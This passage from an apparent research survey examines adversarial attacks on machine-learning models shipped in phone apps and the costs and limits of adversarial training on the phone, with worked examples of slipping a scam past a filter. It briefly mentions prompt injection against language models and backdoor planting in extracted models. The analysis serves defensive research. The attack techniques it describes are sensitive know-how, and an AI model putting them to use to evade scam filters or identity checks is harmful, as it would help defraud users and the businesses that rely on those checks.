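Later tools have dealt with more of the remaining obstacles. TIM, from 2024, rebuilds both the model and the code that prepares its inputs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that 47% of the apps tested were vulnerable. The similarity to Deng's 47.35% is a coincidence, since Deng's figure is a percentage of models.

Some developers compile the model into machine code, which leaves no recognisable model file. Zhou and colleagues thought such models would be safe from REOM, but warned that someone might extend the approach to them. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the tool REDLC has since rebuilt 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy, and attacks made with the rebuilt models reduced the targets' accuracy by 88.65% on average.

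Attackers who can query the model can also work without its gradients. Deng and colleagues used 50,000 queries to train an imitation of a dash-cam app's traffic-light detector. They then made ten adversarial examples against the imitation, and eight fooled the original. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that a similar method from 2024 had an average success rate of 66.6% across ten apps.

Guyomard and colleagues also relied on a converted model in their attack on SafetyCore. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes converting models taken from apps in order to plant hidden behaviour in them.

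An attacker can usually mount a white-box attack on a model stored on a phone, after some engineering work. Huang and colleagues caution that an exposed model doesn't by itself make an app exploitable, because the attacker still has to get the altered input to the model. With the scam filter, a sender can do that easily.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns image models. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. This attack requires no gradients.

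### What on-device training changes

An app that trains its model on the phone needs a backward pass, which the developer must either include in the app or have the app build on the phone. An attacker who installs the app gets the backward pass too, so local training could save the attacker the work that REOM does.

Training and attacking use different gradients, but most of the calculation is the same. In the three-input scam filter, let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the score. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient with respect to the weights, which is g times the inputs, or g × (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The attacker adjusts the picture using the gradient with respect to the inputs, which is g times the weights, or g × (2, −1, 3). Someone who has the app already knows the inputs and the weights, so they only need to compute g. In a deep network, the backward pass computes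 g as a list of error signals for each layer.

If the app trains only the model's last layers, the backward pass can stop there, and the attacker gets no gradients for the earlier ones. However, those earlier layers often come unchanged from a public model. When Huang and Chen followed TensorFlow's official tutorial for adapting a public model, about 98.7% of the resulting model's layers were identical to the original's. An attacker could take the public version of those layers, which supports gradient computation, and attach the app's last layers.

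Local adversarial training doesn't leave even this small gap, because generating attacks takes gradients all the way back to the pixels.

Training on the phone may also remove the minor protection that comes from rounding a model's numbers. Deng and colleagues compared 20 real models with their rounded versions and found that rounding reduced attack success by 5–10% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which the gradients become less useful to an attacker but the model's weaknesses remain. Rounding reduced the success of the C&W attack, which depends less on gradients, by only 1–2%. A model that learns on the phone usually needs more precision than 8-bit integers provide, because small updates would otherwise round to zero. That added precision would make its gradients easier for an attacker to use.

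For most ordinary models, this would save the attacker only a modest amount of work, since REOM already converts more than nine in ten. It could save more for models with custom operations, which caused all of REOM's failures. Deng and colleagues found 20 such models. To train through a custom operation, a developer would have to write its gradient code, which the attacker could reuse.

Nobody appears to have tested whether on-device training makes these attacks easier. Deng and colleagues found no trainable models in their collection. They predicted that on-device training would greatly help white-box attackers, but also thought it would let apps retrain their models to be more robust. Huang and colleagues expect exposed gradients and updates to make new attacks possible, but they cite no experiment. Researchers could test this by packaging the same model with and without training functions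 and comparing how long a successful attack takes on each.

### Does an attack generator in the app help attackers?

Local adversarial training puts an attack generator on the phone, which could save an attacker a lot of work. Of the 100 additional models that AdvDroid defeated, 80 required only reconstructing how the app prepared its inputs. The generator must already prepare inputs the same way, or the app would train its model on the wrong kind of input. An attacker who found the generator might be able to run it with few changes.

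An attacker can also learn from the generator which attacks the defence covers. Suppose the scam filter trains against attacks with ε = 0.1 and, as a result, its final number changes from −0.8 to −0.4. The score of the example picture rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The old attack still lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.1, so the filter now resists it. But a sender who finds "ε = 0.1" in the app can try a larger change. Changing each input by 0.12 lowers the score by 0.72, to −0.02, and the scam gets through. The settings could also show that the app trains only against small changes to every pixel, and the sender might then try a large change to one corner of the picture.

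The usual reply is that none of this is secret. Researchers have published the attack methods in detail, and AdvDroid took its white-box attacks from two open-source toolkits, Foolbox and AdvBox. Security engineers also generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century cryptography rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Adversarial training has no key, so it is a weak defense if it works only while attackers don't know ε.

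The scam filter also supports this reply. A sender who has the new weights doesn't need to read ε, because they can divide the score by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 0.7 / 6, to find that any change above about 0.117 will succeed. For a deep network, they can run PGD with several budgets and see which ones work. Either way, the sender learns more from the weights, which determine how the trained model behaves, than from the settings, which record what the developer trained against.

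Still, a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. Deng and colleagues recommend that developers increase the effort an attack takes until it outweighs the benefit, since neither side is likely to win outright. A ready-made generator works against that aim by helping people who couldn't build one. How much it helps is less clear, because only one skilled person has to write and share a tool, as Zhou and colleagues did when they released REOM's code.

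The generator may not be a very good attack tool. A phone has limited time and battery for training, so its generator will probably take few steps. Zhou and colleagues used 400 steps for each picture, which an attacker with a computer and a copy of the model could easily run.

The reply seems right when the attacker can read the weights. In that case, hiding the generator would delay an attack by the time the attacker needs to write or find another one.

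### Attackers who need the phone

Most of the attackers considered so far can work offline on a computer, where better attack tools are freely available. Using servers with graphics processors, Deng and colleagues took an average of 2.73 minutes per model to generate adversarial examples with white-box access and 62.43 minutes without it. The second figure includes the time spent training an imitation of the model with up to 100,000 queries. An attack generator on the phone adds little for an attacker who already has white-box access.

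An app's attack generator could do much more damage if the developer has sealed the weights in a trusted execution environment. An attacker would otherwise be limited to sending queries, even on their own phone. But if the app generates attacks inside the sealed area and keeps the altered pictures in ordinary storage until it is time to train, anyone who controls the phone could collect them. They would then have adversarial examples made with the model's exact gradients, without ever seeing the weights. If they could also choose the starting pictures, they could use the generator to produce white-box attacks on request.

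A developer could prevent this by keeping the generator, its gradients and every altered picture inside the sealed area, and releasing only the trained model's answers. This would use more of the phone's scarce secure memory. It wouldn't stop query attacks, but the attacker would be no better off than before the app had a generator.

Attacking a personalised model with its exact gradients also requires access to the phone it is on. A thief who can unlock the phone might be able to run the generator on the model, and so might malware if the app let other programs call the generator. A remote attacker would have to use an attack made against the shipped version, which might not work on the personalised model.

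The likely attacker on the bank's identity check already has the phone. Deng and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on a face detector whose format made it hard to run outside its app. They queried it through the app, repeatedly adjusting a patch of 20 by 20 pixels placed over the face. After 5,000 rounds, they had five pictures in which the detector missed the face. They did this without gradients, so a generator in the app would probably have sped up the attack.

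To get through the bank's check, however, a fraudster would have to pass as someone else, which is harder than hiding their own face. They would also need the camera to capture the altered image accurately, or a modified app that replaces the camera's picture with a prepared one.

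## How adversarial training works on a phone, and what it costs

Generating attacks takes up most of the time in adversarial training. Training on an attacked version of every example can easily take ten times as long as training on the originals, and phones have little battery or cooling to spare.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each example as harmfully as the budget allows. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, a paper on adversarial training across many small devices, write the goal as

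min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here δ is the change to the input x. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

Finding the exact worst case for a deep network is impractical, so training settles for what PGD finds in a fixed number of steps, K. The loop goes like this:

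1. Take a batch of labelled examples, such as pictures that the phone's owner has marked as scams or as harmless.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each picture.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights on the altered pictures, using the original labels, and update the weights once.
4. Throw the altered pictures away and start again with the next batch, because the best attack on the old weights may not be the best attack on the new ones.

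One round of adversarial training can be worked out by hand for the three-input scam filter from the previous section. Its weights were 2, −1 and 3, and its final number was −0.8. An attack with ε = 0.1 changed the scam (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), which lowered its score from 0.3 to −0.3. If the app uses a step size of 0.5 and the usual loss for two labels, which is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a scam with score s, one update on the altered scam changes the weights to about 2.11, −0.91 and 3, and the final number to about −0.51. The altered scam now scores about 0.06, so the filter catches it.

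The update also makes the filter hide a harmless picture that it used to let through. The picture, with inputs (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), scored −0.1 before the update and now scores 0.24.

### Counting the passes

Each attack step takes a forward pass, which computes the model's answer, and a backward pass. The weight update takes one more of each. With the K = 10 attack steps that Tang and colleagues used, a batch needs 11 forward-backward passes instead of one. A 20-minute nightly update would take about 220 minutes if the app generated a new attack for every example.

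The ratio depends on which weights the app trains. A backward pass carries error signals back through the layers and uses them to compute a gradient for each weight. In a typical network, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Attack steps need the error signals but not the weight gradients. The table counts the forward pass and each of the two backward calculations as one unit of work and ignores everything else, such as loading pictures.

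| What the app trains | Ordinary training, per example | With ten attack steps | A 20-minute update becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights | 3 units | 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units | 153 minutes |
| Adapters throughout the model | 2 units | 10 × 2 + 2 = 22 units | 220 minutes |
| The last layers only | 1 unit | 10 × 2 + 1 = 21 units | 420 minutes |

Adversarial training would cause the largest relative increase in computation for apps that personalise only the last layers. Ordinary training takes the least computation in these apps because the backward pass normally stops early, but each of the ten attack steps needs a backward pass through the whole network.

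Heat slows long runs further. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained adapters for a language model with three billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro, without adversarial training. Within minutes the phone had slowed to about half its initial speed, and none of the pauses they tried made up the lost time. A short update does some of its work before the phone slows down, so an update with 11 times the work could take more than 11 times as long.

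They also found that training on one user's 405 product reviews used about half a battery charge, and that a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before training finished. With ten attack steps before each update, the 405 reviews would have used about five and a half charges. A scam-picture classifier is far smaller than this language model, so it should need much less energy. Small histories are also manageable. For users with a median of 36 records, training took a median of three minutes, and would take about half an hour with the ten attack steps.

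Training overnight on a charger would solve the battery problem, but the operating system may not allow it. On that iPhone, an app loses access to the graphics processor within seconds of leaving the foreground, so Geyko and colleagues had to keep their app open and the screen on for the whole run. Android is less strict and lets some apps keep working in the background.

### Memory

A ten-step attack needs ten times as many passes as a one-step attack, but it doesn't have to use ten times the memory. During a backward pass, the phone has to hold the layers' intermediate results. Once it has the gradient for the picture, it can discard those results and keep only the original and altered pictures, which take up about 0.6 megabytes each at 224 by 224 pixels. The next step reuses the same space. Peak memory therefore depends on the single pass that needs the most. In an app that already trains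 the whole model, that pass is usually the weight update, which the app would do even without adversarial training.

Adversarial training increases memory use in an app that trains only the last layers. The app can normally discard the earlier layers' intermediate results as it goes, but an attack step needs them for the backward pass.

The phone can save memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest. Geyko and colleagues used this technique to train on texts of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) with peak memory use of 4.1 gigabytes, whereas iOS shut down their app at 512 tokens when they didn't use it. Recomputing cut training speed by 15–23%, and in adversarial training it would slow every attack step by the same proportion.

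If a model still doesn't fit in memory, the phone can move parts of it between memory and storage during each pass. This is slow, and an attack with K steps repeats it K times. Tang and colleagues designed FedProphet to address the delays that limited memory causes.

### Shortcuts and how they fail

The most obvious way to save time is to take one large attack step instead of ten small ones. That needs two passes per batch, so the 20-minute update takes about 40 minutes. But the model can learn to resist the single-step attack without becoming robust. Training can distort the loss so that the gradient at the original picture gives a harmless attack direction, while an attack that recalculates the gradient at each step still succeeds. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero partway through training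 while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, so a phone that tested only with the single-step attack would not detect the problem.

Another option is to use each backward pass for two updates. A method by Shafahi and colleagues computes the gradients for the picture and the weights in the same backward pass, updates both at once, and repeats this several times on each batch. The alteration to the picture carries over from one pass to the next and grows stronger. However, it is always slightly out of date, because each pass computes it against a model that the same pass then changes. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on detecting Android malware, adapts the method to yes-or-no features of apps instead of pictures.

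An app could also store its attacks and reuse them on later nights. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on two-dimensional points and compared two successive rounds of training. After the second round, the boundary between the classes had shifted to suit the newest attacks, and the network made more errors on those from the previous round. Their method therefore trains on both old and new attacks, which improves the result but doesn't save any time. Training only on stored attacks would save time, but the model might learn to resist only those attacks. The app would also have to protect the stored attacks as carefully as the owner's original pictures, because they would be lightly altered copies of them.

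The app could instead attack only some of the examples. Attacking one in five would take an average of three passes per example, or about an hour for the 20-minute update. The nearest evidence comes from federated learning. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by several of the FedProphet researchers, compared training in which all 100 simulated devices attacked their examples with training in which only 20 did. With only 20, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, fell from 33.27% to 19.22%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 64.73% to 74.77%. On a set of clothing pictures, robust accuracy fell from 66.93% to 48.61%. Some devices in these tests never attacked any examples, so a single phone that attacked a random fifth of its examples might do better or worse.

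### Fitting a large model into a small memory

Tang and colleagues start from the observation that robust models need to be large. They used federated adversarial training with ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, to train models of two sizes on CIFAR-10. The small model reached 66.57% accuracy on clean (unaltered) pictures and 54.33% robust accuracy. The larger model needed five times the memory and reached 79.74% and 56.76%, a gain of 13 points in clean accuracy but only about two in robust accuracy. Both gains were substantial on Caltech-256, which has larger pictures and many more categories.

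FedProphet cuts the large model into a chain of smaller parts, seven in these experiments, and trains them in order. Each part gets a temporary output layer so that a device can train it without loading the later parts. The attack alters the picture when training the first part, and the numbers passed on from the previous part when training each later one.

This works only if each part can withstand the changes passed on by the part before it. Suppose a small change in the picture changes the first part's output by at most 0.5. If the second part has learned to withstand changes of 0.5 in its input, the two together withstand the original change, and the same reasoning applies to later parts. FedProphet adds a term to the loss that discourages large outputs, which helps limit how much each part can amplify an attack. A server measures the amplification on all the devices and uses it to set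 the size of the changes that the next part is trained to withstand. The server also gives more powerful devices several parts to train together.

| How the devices trained | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 66.57% | 54.33% | 25.64% | 13.49% |
| Large model, trained whole | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
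| Large model, FedProphet, even mix of devices | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| Large model, FedProphet, mostly weaker devices | 76.47% | 59.51% | 43.39% | 14.93% |
| Large model, FedProphet, one part at a time on every device | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |

FedProphet nearly matched training the whole model when the mix of devices was even, and it was slightly more robust on CIFAR-10. When most of the devices were weaker, it lost almost five points of robustness on the harder images.

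The last row is the most relevant to local adversarial training. A phone training alone has no stronger devices to help it, and if the whole model doesn't fit in its memory, it has to train one part at a time. When every device did that, the large model did worse on Caltech-256 than the small one. Those devices still pooled their updates through the server, which a phone training alone couldn't do.

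Tang and colleagues report that FedProphet cuts memory requirements by 80% and gives speed-ups of 2.4, 1.9, 10.8 and 7.7 times in four settings. They calculated the memory saving from the models' structure. The requirement falls from 302 to about 60 megabytes for the CIFAR-10 model and from 1,130 to about 224 megabytes for the other. The speed-ups are relative to devices that keep moving the whole model in and out of storage, so a device with enough memory would gain much less.

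These results are simulated, not measured on phones. The researchers calculated how long training would take on two sets of ten devices from each device's speed, memory and storage bandwidth. Each set contains one Apple mobile chip, alongside laptop graphics cards and other boards. They also assumed that training could use at most a fifth of a device's memory because other programs would be using the rest. Geyko and colleagues found that their app could use around 6 gigabytes on a phone with 12, although it had special permission from Apple to use more memory than usual. Either of Tang's models should fit within that limit without FedProphet. Splitting the model seems more useful on cheap phones, or inside a trusted execution environment, where memory is much tighter.

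### What phone software can train

LiteRT and Core ML can both update a model on the phone, but the attack step in adversarial training also needs gradients with respect to the input. A developer could probably write the attack steps into LiteRT's training function, though this would take much more work than turning on a built-in feature.

Training speed is a separate problem, because the makers of phone software have concentrated on running models rather than training them. Geyko and colleagues found that MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips, contained fast code for the backward pass through a compressed model, but MLX never called the code, which also gave wrong answers. Their repair made training 1.47 times as fast and cut energy use by about a third. Of ten other packages they examined, only ExecuTorch had fast code for the same calculation, and its developers had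 added it at about the same time. The repair would help adversarial training even more than ordinary training, since attacks consist mostly of forward and backward passes through the whole model.

Many phones also have a separate chip for machine learning, but these chips are built to run models rather than train them. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) used one to help with training. They connected a Hailo-8L accelerator to a Raspberry Pi 5, ran the fixed early layers on the accelerator and trained the last layer on the ordinary processor. For one network, the time per picture fell from 93 to 6 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the backward pass stops at the accelerator, so this setup can't generate attacks on the picture itself.

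The app could attack the numbers coming out of the accelerator instead of the picture, much as FedProphet does with its later parts. This would take very little compute. The last layer would learn to resist changes up to a certain size in its own input, but nobody would know how small a change in the picture could push that input past the limit. FedProphet's argument works only because it trains the earlier parts to limit how much they amplify a change.

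### Has anyone built this defence for phones?

As mentioned earlier, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence paper on adversarial attacks. They reviewed 44 defence papers and 17 attack papers, six of them on adversarial attacks. (Their introduction says they reviewed 71 works, but the table of their selection process gives 61, which matches 17 plus 44.)

They excluded federated and distributed training, which ruled out *FADE* and *FedProphet*. General research on adversarial training would rarely have qualified, since it seldom concerns phones. The gap is in defences designed for, and tested on, models running on phones. An earlier survey by Huckelberry and colleagues covers machine learning on microcontrollers, which are much weaker than phones. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it counts adversarial training among the few defences light enough to be practical. That makes sense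 if the developer trains the model before it reaches the device, since a hardened model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

Huang and colleagues list three tools that mitigate adversarial attacks on phone models, but all three are forms of obfuscation, so an attacker who gets past them can fool the model as easily as an unprotected one.

No released app is known to use local adversarial training. Nobody appears to have searched the app stores for it, so one could exist. But Deng and colleagues' 2022 collection contained no trainable models, and Geyko and colleagues write that today's phone language models ship with the same weights for everyone and don't learn from their users' data.

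### What the training buys

Even if a phone could run the training, the resulting model's robust accuracy would still be modest. Mahdi and colleagues report 49.79% for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Researchers use a set because a defence that happens to confuse one attack is less likely to survive several. Much larger models trained on far more data do better, but they are poorly suited to training on a phone. A filter with two labels instead of ten might also score higher.

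A robust accuracy of 50% protects less well than it sounds against a scammer who has a copy of the model. Researchers measure robust accuracy on a fixed set of pictures, but the scammer can keep trying different ones until one works. If half of all attacks fail, this takes about two attempts on average, and at 90% robust accuracy it takes about ten. Adversarial training therefore increases the number of attempts this scammer needs but doesn't prevent the attack.

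Adversarial training also teaches a model to resist only the kinds of change used in training, so a conspicuous patch may still fool a model that has learned to resist small changes to every pixel. It doesn't particularly help against a new style of forged parcel notice, because that isn't an adversarial example.

Clean accuracy usually falls, as it did for the harmless picture in the worked example. Developers can choose how much to give up. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training that Mahdi and colleagues build on, minimises

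ℓ(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's answer to the original picture and f(x′) its answer to the attacked one. The first term, an ordinary loss written ℓ, penalises wrong answers on the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves the model's answer, and β sets how much that matters. A high β makes the scam filter harder to fool, but it will probably hide more genuine messages. In the identity check, it could mean turning away more real customers.

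Small datasets make this worse. In 2020 Rice and colleagues drew attention to overfitting in adversarial training, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training examples while it falls on new ones. Each of Tang's simulated devices had about 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and shared what it learned with the others. A phone whose owner has corrected the scam filter 20 times has far less data, and too little to measure whether the training helped. If it sets aside ten of those 20 examples for testing, a single example changes the measured robust accuracy by ten points.

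Rounding the weights after training can change the result again. Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that compression may make models more open to adversarial attacks. Deng and colleagues found that attacks succeeded slightly less often on rounded models, but they attribute this to gradient masking, so it doesn't contradict the warning. Rounding can also reduce ordinary accuracy. On one image dataset, Piechocki and colleagues found that the accuracy of MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, fell from 68.26% to 55.53% when its early layers ran in rounded form on the accelerator, even after they tried several methods to repair the damage. Developers should therefore measure robustness on the version of the model that the app will run.

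### Training on a server instead

A developer can run the same training loop on its own servers and send the hardened model to every phone. Generating the attacks then takes none of the phone owner's time or battery. The developer can use many attack steps, train on examples from many sources, and test the final, rounded model on thousands of pictures before release. If a new kind of attack appears, the developer can train against it too and send an update.

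Doing the work once is also far more efficient. If a million phones each spent an extra 200 minutes a night on attacks, that would total more than three million hours, and most of the phones would be training their models to resist much the same changes.

Local training can use examples that never leave the phone, such as scams in the owner's language that imitate the owner's bank. These would help the model more with recognising ordinary scams than with resisting small changes to pixels, and an app could learn from them through personalisation alone, without generating any attacks. Local training also gives each phone different weights, which might stop an attack made on one copy of the model from working on another.

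There is little direct evidence on whether training on phones or on a server produces the more robust model. Tang and colleagues compare FedProphet only with other federated methods, so their results don't show how it compares with a model trained on all the data in one place. Training on a server is clearly better for cost and testing.

A developer might combine the two by hardening the model on a server and then letting each phone personalise it in the ordinary way, but personalisation could gradually undo the hardening. In *FADE*, Tang and colleagues found much lower robustness when most devices contributed updates trained without adversarial examples, which gives some reason to worry. But those devices were training a model together from the start, and a few small updates to a finished model might do less harm.

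The app could check for this damage with a reasonable amount of computation. The developer could include 200 test pictures, and after each update the phone could run a ten-step attack on each picture and restore the old weights if too many attacks succeeded. That would take about 2,000 forward-backward passes, as many as adversarial training on 180 examples. With 200 pictures, the measurement would typically be off by three or four percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a serious loss of robustness.

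## Whether an attack made on one phone works on another

If every phone has the same model, a remote sender can develop an attack using their own copy and expect it to work on everyone else's, whether the model came with an app or with the operating system. Local training could make the copies differ, so an attack developed on the shipped model would have to transfer to the victim's locally trained copy.

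### A second phone

The three-input scam filter shows what difference can do. On the first phone, its weights are 2, −1 and 3 and its final number is −0.8, and an attack with ε = 0.1 got a scam past it. Suppose the filter on a second phone has learned from other pictures and now has weights 1, 1 and 2 and a final number of −0.6. It gives the unaltered scam (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) the same score as the first phone does:

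1(0.5) + 1(0.2) + 2(0.1) − 0.6 = 0.3

The sender's altered picture, made for the first phone, is (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). On the second phone it scores

1(0.4) + 1(0.3) + 2(0.0) − 0.6 = 0.1

so the filter still catches it. The attack raised the second input because that lowers the score on the first phone, but on the second phone it raises the score. An attack made for the second phone would lower all three inputs, to (0.4, 0.1, 0.0). That picture scores −0.1 and gets through.

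The difference between the two phones' weights stopped the attack carried over from the first phone, but it didn't protect the second phone against an attack made using its own weights. To get a scam past the second phone, a sender with that phone's weights needs an ε just above 0.075, while a sender with only the first phone's weights needs one just above 0.15. If nobody would notice a change that large, the carried-over attack still works.

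*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns against confusing resistance to transferred attacks with resistance to direct ones. A low transfer rate may mean only that the attacker developed the attack on an unsuitable model, and the target may still be easy to fool directly.

Differences between phones don't protect the bank's identity check from a fraudster who attacks the copy on the phone they're holding. They could hinder only a gang that makes one attack and distributes it to many accomplices.

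### Forty participants who attack each other

The closest published test of whether attacks made on one copy of a model work on other copies comes from federated learning. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) simulated 40 participants and divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among them. The participants' models were MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. Each participant made attacks on its own model with ten steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, then tried them on every other participant's model. To imitate an outsider, the researchers trained a separate model and made attacks on it.

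The researchers compared three ways of training. In the first, all participants shared one model. In the second, each trained a model alone on its own data. In the third, the personalised version, participants jointly trained three models, and each combined the models' answers in proportions that suited its own data. An attacker who took part would know the three models but not another participant's proportions. The researchers ran each version with and without adversarial training, which altered half of the training examples.

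| How the participants trained | Clean accuracy | Under attack by another participant | Under attack by an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local, ordinary | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised, ordinary | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Shared, adversarial | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local, adversarial | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Personalised, adversarial | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Shared adversarial training appears to work very well against outsiders but much less well against participants, who have the exact model. Someone who installs a phone app also has the exact model, so we can infer little about phones from the 77% figure.

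Models given purely local adversarial training lost only two points of accuracy under attack, but their accuracy was already low. They classified about 30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and guessing among the ten categories would get 10%. The two-point gap is also hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's pictures and attacked accuracy on altered versions of the attacker's pictures. A phone should start from a better position because it can adapt a developer's finished model, which these participants never had.

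pFedDef, the personalised adversarial version, did best against attacks from other participants, with 48% accuracy. This is a 60% relative improvement over shared adversarial training, but pFedDef lost 14 points of clean accuracy.

Local training did better on a dataset of news articles that the models had to label as real or fake. This two-label task resembles the scam filter more closely than CIFAR-10 does. Models trained alone reached 79% clean accuracy, compared with 61% for the shared model. Under attack by another participant, their accuracy was 23% after ordinary training and 48% after adversarial training. The shared model got every attacked article wrong, even after adversarial training. (Kim and colleagues write that adversarial training made local models less accurate and less robust on every dataset, but their own table shows otherwise here.)

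Random guessing would score about 50% on this task, so 48% is a weak defence. Results also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. On a third dataset, of celebrity photographs, local and personalised adversarial training both scored 35% against attacks from other participants, but the personalised models had 78% clean accuracy and the local ones 58%.

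### Is it difference or robustness?

The CIFAR-10 results roughly separate the effects of adversarial training and personalisation. Adding adversarial training to personalised models raised their accuracy under attack by another participant from 13% to 48%. Replacing one shared adversarially trained model with personalised ones raised it by less, from 30% to 48%.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on how much the models differ. They measured inter-boundary distance, which compares how far an input must move in a given direction before each of two models changes its answer. In the scam-filter example, the attack made for the first phone changes that phone's answer at ε = 0.05 and the second phone's at 0.15, so the distance is 0.10 (they use ℓ2 distances, but the idea is the same). Between personalised models, the average distance in adversarial directions rose from 4.48 to 32.7 when they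 added adversarial training. They conclude that the training made the models differ more.

That conclusion seems too strong. If adversarial training doubled the change needed to fool each of two models, the distance between them would also double, even if the same attack still worked best on both. Another measurement, which compares the directions of the models' gradients and is higher for less similar models, rose only from 0.78 to 0.85, a small change relative to the standard deviation of about 0.5. The training seems mostly to have made the models harder to fool, which would help even a phone whose model closely resembles everyone else's.

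### How far do copies drift apart?

The worked example favours the defence, because one of the second phone's weights has a different sign from the first phone's. The single adversarial update described earlier changed the first phone's weights from (2, −1, 3) to about (2.11, −0.91, 3). All the signs stayed the same, so the best attack on the shipped filter was still the best attack on the updated one. The update made the filter more robust, but a sender who had never seen the new weights could still get past it by raising ε from 0.1 to just over 0.11. Bringing the second weight to zero would take about a dozen updates of that size, and updates usually get smaller as a model improves on its examples.

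Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, put this reasoning in general terms. Let w_A and w_V be the attacker's and the victim's weights, and L_A and L_V the two models' losses on the same altered picture. They assume that the loss cannot change faster than some constant ι times the change in the weights, so

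|L_A − L_V| ≤ ι‖w_A − w_V‖

If two models' weights are close enough, an attack that produces a large loss on one must also produce a large loss on the other. When the weights are far apart, the inequality does not determine whether the attack transfers, because models with very different weights can still give similar answers.

They then give an upper limit on how far apart two models can get after starting from the same weights. The limit grows with the step size, the number of updates, the size of the gradients and the difference between the two users' mixes of labels. (As printed, their formula adds up the differences in label shares before taking the absolute value, which would always give zero. They presumably meant the sum of the absolute differences, which their experiments use.) Most of these factors would be small for a phone that makes a few small updates to a finished model.

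The label mix is a crude measure of how much users differ. Two owners who each receive one scam for every four harmless pictures would count as identical, even if one gets forged bank letters in German and the other gets fake parcel notices in English. Their filters could become more different than the label mix implies.

However, the experiments show that an attack can transfer even when the copies of the model differ. Xiong and colleagues gave participants CIFAR-10 pictures or photographs of house numbers and made attacks with ε = 8/255. Without adversarial training, the victims' models classified fewer than 1% of the altered pictures correctly, even when participants had very different mixes of labels. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the weights grew, but in Xiong's experiments the differences between ordinary participants were too small to provide useful protection.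 *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) similarly found that varied data and decentralised training reduce transfer.

Adversarial training helped much more, although uneven data made it less effective. For one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under four transferred attacks was 78–84% with evenly mixed data and 45–49% with uneven data. The harm from training on less balanced data outweighed any protection the participants gained from differing from one another.

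These participants regularly returned to shared weights, whereas a phone that only trains locally could drift from them for months. But each time the developer released a new model, every phone would have the same weights again unless it repeated its local training.

In a more encouraging test, Kim and colleagues let participants continue training on their own data after shared training had finished, much as a phone would adapt a shipped model. The more the participants trained locally, the better their models resisted attacks made on other participants' models. Models that had started with shared adversarial training eventually became about as robust as pFedDef, but their clean accuracy eventually fell because they overfitted to the local data.

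This test also used uneven data. When the researchers made participants' data more alike, ordinary personalised models became less robust to attacks made on other participants' models, while pFedDef models became more robust. Scam filters on different phones might have fairly similar data, since scammers send the same pictures to many people.

### Which layers change

An app that trains only a model's last layers or an adapter may leave most of the shared weakness in place. The backbone is the large pre-trained part of an image model, which turns a picture into an internal summary for the last layers to classify. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones. They made attacks on one classifier and tried them on others with the same backbone, in about 20,000 combinations.

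Attacks made on related classifiers worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the target's developer had trained only the last layers. They were much less effective when the developer had trained all the weights.

They also tried attacking the backbone alone. Their attack needs no labels and no knowledge of what the finished classifier does. It changes a picture x into x′ so as to maximise

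1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

where B is the backbone's summary and cos measures how closely two summaries point in the same direction. If the summary changes enough, the last layers receive a description of what is effectively another picture. The attack came close to white-box performance, and it stayed effective even when the developer had trained all the weights.

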